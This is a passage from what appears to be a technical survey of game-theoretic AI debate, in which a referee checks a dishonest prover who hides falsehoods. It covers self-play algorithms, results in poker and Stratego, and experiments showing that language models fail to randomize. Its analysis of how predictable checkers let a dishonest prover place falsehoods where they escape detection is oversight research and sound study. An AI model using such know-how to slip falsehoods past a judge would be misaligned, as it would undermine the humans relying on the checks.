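In the circuit protocol, the referee can do all the randomizing because it only has to draw numbers uniformly from a field. In other games, the right probabilities depend on something only the provers know. Suppose an argument has a million lines, and the referee has time to check one. Both provers know that only three lines could plausibly be false, and its author has put a falsehood in one of them. If the referee picks a line at random, it finds the falsehood one time in a million, compared with a third of the time if the honest prover picks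 one of the three at random.

The honest prover still doesn't have to randomize. It can send the referee a list of the three lines and let the referee draw one at random. The list can be public as long as the draw stays hidden.

The same approach works in any game where each prover sends a single private message. By the sampling bound for short lists, a prover can get within 0.1 of the value with a list of about $35m$ messages of $m$ bits each. Each prover can send such a list, and the referee can draw one message from each list.

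A game with many rounds can have too many plans to list, and each plan can be too long to send. The referee can instead give each prover a secret random seed before play begins, as a developer can give one to a debater. A referee with private coins can therefore remove the need for honest provers to toss coins in any refereed game, with a small loss in winning probability. In the circuit protocol, truthful answers depend only on the questions, so the prover needs no separate seed.

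The referee generally can't compute the right mixed strategy. Even when each player makes a single move, the algorithm for near-optimal strategies in *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* relies on instant answers to NP questions, which a referee does not have access to.

Unless PSPACE = EXP, a referee cannot take over either prover's part in a game for an EXP-complete problem, although it can supply all the randomness. If it could draw near-optimal moves for one prover, only the other prover would be left, and games with a single prover decide only problems in PSPACE. If it could draw such moves for both, it could play the whole game by itself.

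A referee can sometimes use the provers to sample from a distribution that it could not sample alone. In refereed learning, the provers' two models may disagree on only a few of exponentially many possible cases, so a random test would almost never find one. A dishonest prover who chose the test cases would pick ones that favored its own model. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman devised a way to give the referee correctly distributed random cases from the set where the models disagree, as long as one prover is honest. The number of cases the referee needs grows with $1+1/\varepsilon^2$, where the chosen model's error rate may be at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the better model's. An honest prover may need exponential time to do its part, and they prove that no general protocol with this kind of accuracy can avoid this if the provers can examine the models only by running them.

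## Self-play experiments in games with known solutions

When the referee cannot work out the right probabilities, a prover has to learn them, and AI developers usually use self-play for this. Researchers have tested self-play most thoroughly on card and board games whose equilibria they can compute, because they can then measure exactly how exploitable a learned strategy is. Plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies in these games, but several methods correct this.

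### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, the three-card game mentioned earlier, is small enough to solve by hand. The cards are a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means passing without betting. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and loses the chip already in the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

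The first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for each bluffing probability $b$ between 0 and 1/3.

| First player's card | Opening move | Reply to a bet after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability $b$ | Folds |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability $b + 1/3$ |
| King | Bets with probability $3b$ | Calls |

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to bet a jack after a check a third of the time, call with a queen a third of the time, and always bet or call with a king. The first player then loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, so the game's value is −1/18.

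The first player can avoid randomizing its opening move by setting $b = 0$, but it must always randomize when it holds the queen and faces a bet. Suppose $b = 0$ and the first player calls with probability $c$. A second player who holds the jack loses one chip by checking. If it bets, it faces a queen or a king with equal probability, and its average result is

$$\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12\big[(1-c) - 2c\big] = -1 + \tfrac12(1-3c).$$

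Bluffing is therefore profitable if $c$ is below 1/3. If $c$ is above 1/3, the second player stops bluffing and bets only with the king, so calling with the queen loses money. With a pure strategy, the first player can guarantee no better than a loss of 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times the loss under optimal play.

### Why plain self-play cycles

In plain gradient self-play, each player shifts probability toward whatever does well against the other's current policy. Suppose the players in matching pennies show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first player wants the coins to match, so its chance of winning grows with $p$ at the rate $2q-1$. The second player's chance of winning grows with $q$ at the rate $1-2p$. With a step size $\eta$, the updates are

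$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta(2q_t-1), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(1-2p_t).$$

Let $\eta$ be 0.1, and let play start at $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$. The first player shows heads too often, so the second player lowers $q$ to 0.46. Tails is now the better choice for the first player, who lowers $p$ to 0.692 at the next update. The first player keeps lowering $p$ as long as $q$ is below 0.5, even after $p$ has fallen below 0.5.

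| Updates | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

After 32 updates, the players have gone once around the equilibrium and are nearly twice as far from it as at the start. But their average policies over those updates are 0.502 and 0.527, close to the equilibrium. Adding up the first player's updates shows why:

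$$\bar q - \frac12 = \frac{p_T - p_0}{2\eta T}.$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over $T$ updates. The numerator never exceeds 1, so the difference shrinks as $T$ grows. This formula holds only until a probability reaches 0 or 1, which eventually happens because the spiral widens. The averages still converge if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

In a game with several decisions, averaging policies means averaging the sequence probabilities described earlier. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that this is equivalent to drawing one of the past policies at random before the game and following it to the end. A developer who wants to deploy the average has to store many old networks or train a new one to imitate them. The latest network alone may be highly exploitable.

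### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimization

Some algorithms accept that the current policy will keep moving and guarantee that the average converges. Regret matching keeps a running total, for each action, of how much more the player would have won by always taking that action:

$$R_T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a) - u_t(x_t)\big], \qquad x_{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b),0)}.$$

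Here $x_t$ is the player's policy in round $t$, $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's policy in that round, and $u_t(x_t)$ is the average payoff of $x_t$. If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly.

In the two-line game, the honest prover should name line A a third of the time. Suppose both provers start with even splits. Naming A would win with probability 1/2 and naming B with probability 1/4, while the even split wins with probability 3/8. The regrets are 1/8 for A and −1/8 for B, so the honest prover names A every time in round two. Meanwhile, the author switches to putting the falsehood in B. This changes the honest prover's regrets to 1/8 for A and 3/8 for B, so it names A a quarter of the time in round three.

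The regrets grow slowly because the policy weights actions by their positive regrets. Under those weights, each round's new regrets average to zero. When the algorithm adds them, the cross terms in the sum of squared positive regrets cancel, so the sum grows by at most $|A|\Delta^2$ per round. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs. Hence

$$\frac{\max_a R_T(a)}{T} \le \frac{\Delta\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

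If neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, the exploitabilities of their average strategies add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. In the two-line game, 20,000 rounds are enough to reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.01.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies this rule separately at every information set. It scores an action by the player's expected payoff after taking it, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that information set. It leaves out the player's own probability of getting there. A player who rarely checks with the king therefore still learns what to do after checking. The regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, which gives

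$$\frac{R_T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta\,|I|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $|I|$ is the player's number of information sets. For the first player in Kuhn poker, with six information sets and payoffs from −2 to 2, the bound is about $34/\sqrt T$. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes more than 11 million iterations.

CFR does far better in practice than its bound guarantees. Rudolph and colleagues ran it on phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks, and on 3×3 Dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. These games have millions of information sets, so the bound guarantees nothing after 512 iterations, but the measured exploitability was already low by then.

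| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.102 | 0.287 | 0.193 |
| CFR | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| CFR+ | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, and discounted CFR gives older regrets less weight. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player uses a best reply to the average of the opponent's past strategies.

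Fictitious play can also easily lose its convergence guarantee in implementation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a variant in Kuhn poker that assumes the opponent is equally likely to hold either remaining card, whatever the opponent has just done. This variant got stuck at an exploitability of 0.33. The classical convergence theorem does not cover it because the theorem applies to players who choose among complete plans.

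The best-known successes of the regret approach were in poker. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, would lose less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, even to a perfect opponent. In 2017, Libratus beat champion players at the no-limit version. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus used very large bets that top players did not make at the time.

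### Making the current policy converge

CFR in its basic form works through the whole game tree, and versions that learn from sampled games with neural networks have to cope with very noisy estimates. This has led researchers to modify self-play so that the latest policy itself settles down. Magnetic mirror descent does this with two penalties. At each decision, it picks the new policy

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\; u_t(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(x,\rho) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(x,x_t).$$

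The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(x,y)=\sum_a x(a)\ln\frac{x(a)}{y(a)}$, measures how far $x$ is from $y$. The first penalty pulls the policy toward a fixed reference policy $\rho$, the "magnet", and the second limits the size of each step. The solution is

$$x_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big[x_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta u_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

If $\rho$ is uniform, the first penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus, a reward of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy $-\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a)$.

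In matching pennies with a uniform magnet, each update near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/4}}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

Without the magnet, $\alpha$ is 0 and the factor is always above 1, so play spirals outward. With $\alpha = 0.05$, play spirals inward if the step size $\eta$ is below about 0.4 and outward if it is larger, so $\eta$ has to suit the strength of the magnet's pull.

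*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) proved that this method converges exponentially fast to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. The method was competitive with CFR in games small enough to store as tables.

A quantal response equilibrium generally differs from the true one. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is an even split, so an entropy bonus does not move it. The two-line game shows the bias. Let $q$ be the probability that the honest prover names A and $y$ the probability that the author puts the falsehood there. Both equal 1/3 in equilibrium. If both provers receive an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, play settles where

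$$\alpha\ln\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{1-3y}{2}, \qquad \alpha\ln\frac{1-y}{y} = \frac{3q-1}{2}.$$

| Bonus strength $\alpha$ | Honest prover names A | Honest prover's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 35.9% | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 38.9% | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | 44.4% | 0.055 |

At the true equilibrium, the honest prover wins equally often whether it names A or B, so the bonus pushes it toward an even split. The drift stops only when the author has moved enough falsehoods to B that naming A more often would lose more than the bonus adds. More training with the same bonus does not remove this error.

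One remedy is to reduce $\alpha$ gradually. Another is to move the reference policy, which is how Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) works. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Each player pays a penalty for departing from its reference policy and receives the penalty its opponent pays, so the game remains zero-sum.
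2. The players learn in this modified game until their policies settle.
3. Those policies become the new references, and the process starts again.

Their example is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, a penalty strength of 0.2, and reference policies that play heads 99.9% of the time. The first round of learning settles at about 90% heads for the first player and 26% for the second. Solving the same equations for later rounds gives 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. After the fourth round, both figures are 50% to the nearest percent. The sequence converges to a true equilibrium because the penalty vanishes once a player's policy equals its reference.

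### Comparisons across larger games

To find out which methods work with neural networks, Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on the four phantom and Dark Hex games and a version of Liar's Dice. They first trained each algorithm on each game with 50 combinations of settings and three random seeds, for 5,250 runs. They then repeated the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

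The three generic policy-gradient methods (magnetic mirror descent, the widely used PPO, and its variant PPG) had the lowest exploitability overall, at roughly the same level. R-NaD and a method based on fictitious play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. In most of the games, a neural version of CFR was uncompetitive, as was PSRO, which computes best replies to mixtures of earlier policies.

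The winning methods could still be exploited considerably. Magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex, more than a hundred times the figures for discounted CFR. Exploitability here is a best-responding opponent's average score over both roles, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1, so at 0.14 that opponent would win about 57% of games if there were no draws. PSRO's median exploitability in phantom tic-tac-toe across its settings was 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

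The strength of the entropy bonus greatly affected the results. The generic methods did best on average with values between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have dismissed PPO because they tested it with too little regularization. They also caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each rival approach, and that exploitability was still falling when training ended.

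Their games also include ordinary 3×3 Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic plan that always wins. PSRO found an equilibrium there in some runs. The abrupt version slightly changes the penalty for hitting an occupied cell, and its value to the first player is 0.384. Because the game has no chance moves, the earlier argument about such games implies that neither player can secure that value without randomizing.

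The ranking of methods has not held everywhere. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) trained policies partly inside a learned simulation of the game, with ten seeds per method. In phantom tic-tac-toe, R-NaD trained this way reached its usual final exploitability with about a quarter of the real play. For two larger games, they trained opponents to exploit each policy and added up the two players' estimated losses, which gives a lower bound on exploitability.

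| Method | Goofspiel with 13 cards | Battleship on a 5×5 board |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| The same with NashDreamer | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| The same with NashDreamer | 0.17 | 1.17 |

R-NaD did better in Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, and magnetic mirror descent did better in Battleship. Holeček and Lisý used the same settings for magnetic mirror descent in every game, so tuning might change these rankings. In Goofspiel, they found no difference in win rates when NashDreamer's policies played the ordinary ones directly, but the exploitability estimates differed because a trained opponent could find a weakness that didn't show up in direct matches.

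### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. DeepNash, the system Perolat and colleagues built with R-NaD, won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and placed third there.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that those games were a weak test. Most strong players had left the site, and the opponents did not know they faced a program with a fixed strategy whose weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

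Sokota and colleagues' system, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for wins and draws. Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000, while they estimate that DeepNash cost at least $3 million to train.

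Ataraxos starts training with strong regularization and large updates, then reduces both, as the matching-pennies calculation would suggest. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularization too quickly, the policy improved rapidly at first, but then its entropy collapsed. After that, the policy improved little and was often easy to exploit.

Before each move, Ataraxos also simulates play from the current position and adjusts its policy for that position, with a penalty for large departures from the trained policy. This search raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1733 because the search found moves that worked against the network's own policy but not against other opponents.

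Plain policy-gradient self-play has since worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The best version to deploy used a moving average of the network's parameters over recent training, which takes far fewer resources than storing old policies. But averaging parameters differs from averaging strategies and has no comparable guarantee.

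These victories do not show that either system is close to equilibrium. Nobody can compute an exact best reply in games of this size, and even a champion who looks for weaknesses over 20 games may miss some.

### Playing the likeliest action

Always taking a trained policy's most probable action removes the mixing that training produced. In Kuhn poker, this triples the first player's worst-case loss, from 1/18 to 1/6 of a chip per hand. If $b$ is below 1/6, the first player always checks and folds the queen to a bet, so the second player can bluff with every jack. If $b$ is above 1/6, the first player bets only with the king and always calls with the queen, so the second player can fold to every bet and never bluff.

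Lowering the randomness a little can still help. Software controls the randomness with a temperature $\tau$, raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the two-line game, for example, the honest prover trained with an entropy bonus of 0.1 names A 38.9% of the time.

| Temperature | Names A | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 0.028 |
| 0.65 | 33.3% | 0 |
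| 0.5 | 28.8% | 0.045 |
| 0 | Never | 0.333 |

A temperature of about 0.65 fully cancels the bias from the bonus, but always taking the most likely action gives the author a safe place for every falsehood. The best temperature depends on the game and the training, so a developer has to find it by measuring exploitability.

A lower temperature can also remove rare blunders. In the board game Diplomacy, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* reports that a temperature of 0.5 minimized the estimated exploitability of the starting policy. Perolat and colleagues removed very unlikely actions from DeepNash's policy because its network gave every move, however bad, some probability. Ataraxos samples its moves from the policy its search produces.

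Fully deterministic play can even improve on a mixed strategy whose probabilities are poor. In *Strategy Purification*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh solved simplified versions of large games and found that making the solutions deterministic led to significantly stronger play in the full games. An equilibrium of the simplified game need not be an equilibrium of the full game, so its exact probabilities may not be worth preserving. This does not mean that a deterministic strategy is safe against an opponent who has studied it.

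*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured exact exploitability in Liar's Dice at temperature 1, but used temperature 0 for the card game dou dizhu and 0.1 for matches against the poker program Slumbot. A match against a fixed opponent may reward low-temperature play that another opponent could exploit.

### From small games to language

The reasons for cycling and entropy bias depend only on the structure of the game, so they apply to AI debaters whenever hidden information makes mixing necessary. The exploitability figures do not apply to debate, because a player in phantom tic-tac-toe chooses among at most nine squares and exact rules determine the winner, while a debater chooses among an enormous number of possible texts and a fallible judge scores the result. Ataraxos played 163 million games, and training a debater on that many debates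 would be far more expensive.

Language models are also first trained on human writing, which may teach them to talk about mixed strategies without teaching them to play one. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that forum posts and coaching examples about poker usually explain memorable decisions and rarely show how often a player should take each action across all the hands it might hold. The paper cites earlier work in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could discuss optimal poker but failed to play it.

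Developers often train language models with a penalty for moving away from the original model, which acts like the magnet in magnetic mirror descent. The penalty can stabilize training, but it also preserves some of the original model's behavior. Suppose the honest prover in the two-line game starts as a model that names A 90% of the time, with a penalty of strength 0.1. If the author's reference is still an even split, the honest prover settles at naming A 44% of the time. Its exploitability is 0.053, nearly twice what it was with an even reference.

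Without enough regularization, a language model's entropy can also fall during self-play. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this in models that set and solved their own problems. High entropy alone would not show that a debater mixes strategies well, because an entropy bonus on text rewards varied wording as much as varied strategy. A prover in the three-line game could phrase its requests to check lines 1 and 2 in a hundred ways, but if it never asked about line 3, the author would win every time by putting the falsehood there.

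## Experiments on whether language models can randomize

To play a mixed strategy, a language model has to find the right probabilities and then make choices that follow them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested these two abilities separately on six ready-made models. Without outside help, the models usually gave the same answer each time they saw the same prompt, often after correctly calculating that they should mix. With a random-number tool, all six could follow probabilities that Foster prescribed. When they had to choose the probabilities themselves, an informed opponent could still exploit at least four of them.

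### A game with one growing prize

Foster used a version of matching pennies from an experiment on people by the economists Goeree and Holt. One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. The table gives the prizes as multiples of a base amount, with Row's prize first.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

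Foster set $k$ to 2, 4 or 8. If Row picks Top with probability $p$, Column can expect $p + 2(1-p)$ from Left and $2p + (1-p)$ from Right. These are equal only at $p = 1/2$, and any other $p$ gives Column a better choice. Row's own prize $k$ doesn't come into it. Column must likewise leave Row indifferent. If Column picks Left with probability $q$, this requires

$$kq + (1-q) = q + 2(1-q), \qquad \text{so } q = \frac1k.$$

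As $k$ rises from 2 to 8, Row should keep choosing Top half the time, while Column should go from choosing Left 50% of the time to 12.5%. The game therefore tests whether Row responds to its own prize or to Column's incentives.

Refereed games are zero-sum, but Foster's game is equivalent to a zero-sum game only at $k = 2$, where the two prizes always add up to 3. If Column were trying to minimize Row's prize, Row's optimal probability of Top would be $1/k$, which falls as the prize grows. For the same reason, the honest prover in the two-line game should name the line with the better check less often.

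The models tested were three with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None of the commercial models is its developer's strongest. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings. It did not mention equilibrium or ask the model to randomize.

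Letters such as J and F stood for the actions. Foster used three pairs of letters, assigned each pair to the actions both ways, and listed the actions in both orders, which made 12 versions of every prompt. Each reply came from a fresh conversation. At each of three base prizes, Foster collected 40 replies per version from each downloadable model and 10 from each commercial one.

### Even averages, nearly pure play

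The table gives the results when the models reasoned before answering and had no random-number tool.

| | Row picks Top, $k=4$ | Row picks Top, $k=8$ | Column picks Left, $k=4$ | Column picks Left, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
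| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

At the highest prize, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, much like the 96% of human subjects who did so in the original experiment. If Row always picks Top, Column can exploit this by always picking Right. At $k = 8$, this raises Column's average earnings from 1.5 base prizes to 2 and cuts Row's from 1.875 to 1.

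At $k = 2$, the models playing Row almost always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432, while the commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Row's results look perfect, with every model choosing Top in 49 to 50% of its replies, only because Foster had listed each action first equally often. Nemotron's figures as Column, close to 47%, arose in the same way. These models resemble the deterministic prover described earlier, which leaves out each line equally often across 300 questions but loses every debate to an opponent with a copy of it.

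Gemma 4 and Haiku came closest to real mixing when they played Column. They chose Left in 15 to 19% of replies, at fairly similar rates across the 12 versions. Their rates barely changed between $k = 4$ and $k = 8$, although the equilibrium rate halves.

Foster read 68 replies in full to find out how the models got from a calculation to a choice. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Column players often picked Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, as if the probabilities were scores for the two actions. Others noted that both actions earned the same and broke the tie by choosing the one with the higher joint earnings.

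The options do tie, as they do in the two-line game, but a fixed choice would give the opponent a better reply. The models' arguments omitted this second point.

Gemini even made inconsistent predictions in its two roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would pick Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, so it picked Right. If two copies of Gemini had played each other at $k = 8$, Row would have earned about 1.01 base prizes per game on average, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium.

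### Following prescribed probabilities

Foster's second task removed the opponent and the prizes. The model's instructions were to choose one letter with probability $\pi$ and the other with probability $1-\pi$, for nine values of $\pi$ from 1% to 99%. With reasoning on, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always chose the more likely letter when the two probabilities differed. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

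The models' average error across the nine targets was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. They did no better than a rule that always chooses the likelier letter and splits perfectly at $\pi = 1/2$, which would have an average error of 15.4 points.

Qwen3.8's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Using a keyword search, Foster found that Gemma 4 stated the outcome of an imagined draw in about 65% of its replies. It still always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal.

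Showing the models their past choices replaced one pattern with another. When told to split their choices evenly over ten decisions, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would do so in only about 12. An opponent who noticed this habit could predict most choices from the one before. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a similar tendency to avoid repetition and compares it to the gambler's fallacy.

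### What a random-number tool fixes

In another set of runs, the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They had to decide whether to call it and how to turn the number into a choice. To measure exploitability, Foster split each prompt's replies in half, found the opponent's best action against one half and calculated what that action earned against the other. The last two columns of the table give the opponent's gain over its equilibrium earnings, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

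| Model | Error on prescribed probabilities, without and with tool | Game decisions that used the tool, $k=4$ and $8$ | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 points | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 points | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 points | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 → 0.9 points | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
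| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 → 1.4 points | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 → 1.0 points | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

The tool almost completely solved the problem of following given probabilities. Even draws from the exact probabilities would show an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 points for the others, because the samples are finite.

The tool helped less in the game, where some models stopped using it when the prize was large. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions at $k = 2$ but in only 7% at the higher prizes, and it continued to choose Top almost every time. Nemotron usually called the tool but often used the wrong probabilities. As Column at $k = 8$, it chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

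An opponent could earn about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but this is weak evidence that those two could not be exploited. Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen3.8's but comes from a quarter as many replies, and its confidence interval extends to 9.3%. When the right mix is known, Foster recommends prescribing the probabilities as well as supplying the tool.

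### Choosing to randomize in a horse race

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) also supplied the randomness from outside, but as a ready-made move. The game comes from the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7, and in each of seven rounds both players simultaneously pick a horse they haven't used. The faster horse wins a point, and if the speeds are equal, the players split the point.

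Yang found numerically that picking an unused horse uniformly at random is an equilibrium strategy, and a short argument confirms it. If one player does this, every pairing of the two players' horses is equally likely whatever order the other player uses, so the other player gains nothing by choosing one order over another.

Before each move, the system privately suggested a randomly chosen unused horse. Five models played ten tournaments in every pairing, under prompts that contained the Tian Ji story, only the rules, or a statement that uniform random play was the equilibrium. Yang measured how strongly each choice indicated that a model was following the suggestions. In the first round, for example, choosing the suggested horse multiplied the odds that the model was following them by 4.6, and choosing another horse multiplied those odds by 0.4.

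The weaker models, including GPT-4.1 mini, ignored the suggestions under every prompt. The stronger ones, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, followed them much more often when the prompt revealed the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong. Against weaker opponents, they tried to exploit predictable play instead.

Yang's and Foster's results both show that a model with access to randomness may not use it. Yang's stronger result depends on a prompt that revealed the answer, so it shows that the model will follow advice more than that it can recognize when mixing is needed. The measure would also count a model as not randomizing if it randomized by its own method.

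### Single choices, repeated choices and random strings

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found the same preference for the more likely option in eight earlier models. Asked to answer "1" with probability 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. Asked for several decisions in one reply, they still chose the more likely option first, but their later decisions compensated for it. Over ten decisions, the average rate approached the target, but the number of 1s varied too little from one reply to the next.

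This may explain why *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion. It reports that larger models generate samples well, and that some of their samples match the target distribution more closely than a true random sampler's would. Such a close match can be a sign that the model is filling a quota, which makes its choices predictable.

Yang and Zhang also used a zero-sum matching-pennies game in which the optimal strategy is to show heads 40% of the time. The models worked out the correct strategy but didn't follow it. As the payoffs varied, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 almost always chose the action with the larger equilibrium probability, while three other models followed less regular patterns.

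This can be reconciled with Foster's finding that Row players follow their own prize, because Row's equilibrium in Foster's game is exactly even. Neither action is more likely, so the prize can act as a tie-breaker. When Qwen3.8 and Gemini played Column, where one action was more likely, they chose it at least 96% of the time at the higher prizes.

In the two-line game, the author could beat a prover with either habit every time. A prover that favored the better check would always name line A, and one that picked the likelier action would always name line B, so the author could put the falsehood in the other line.

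Move frequencies can be misleading in repeated play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four open models play 50-round games against copies of themselves. For matching pennies, they told the models in the prompt that the equilibrium was an even split. The three larger models chose heads and tails almost equally often, but by alternating between them. When these models always took their most likely output, the two copies alternated in perfect synchrony, and for two of the three models one copy won all 50 rounds.

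Foster cites an earlier version of this work for the finding that models settle into nearly pure play in matching pennies. In the current version, only the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, drifts toward one action. The two descriptions are closer than they seem, because an opponent who can see past rounds can predict a player that alternates as easily as one that repeats the same action. None of the four models came near equilibrium in 12 randomly generated games that had only a mixed equilibrium.

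The circuit in the paper's title does not explain these failures. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced Llama-3-8B's tendency to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma to internal activity triggered by the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Adjusting that activity changed the model's choices in that game but did not reliably control them in matching pennies.

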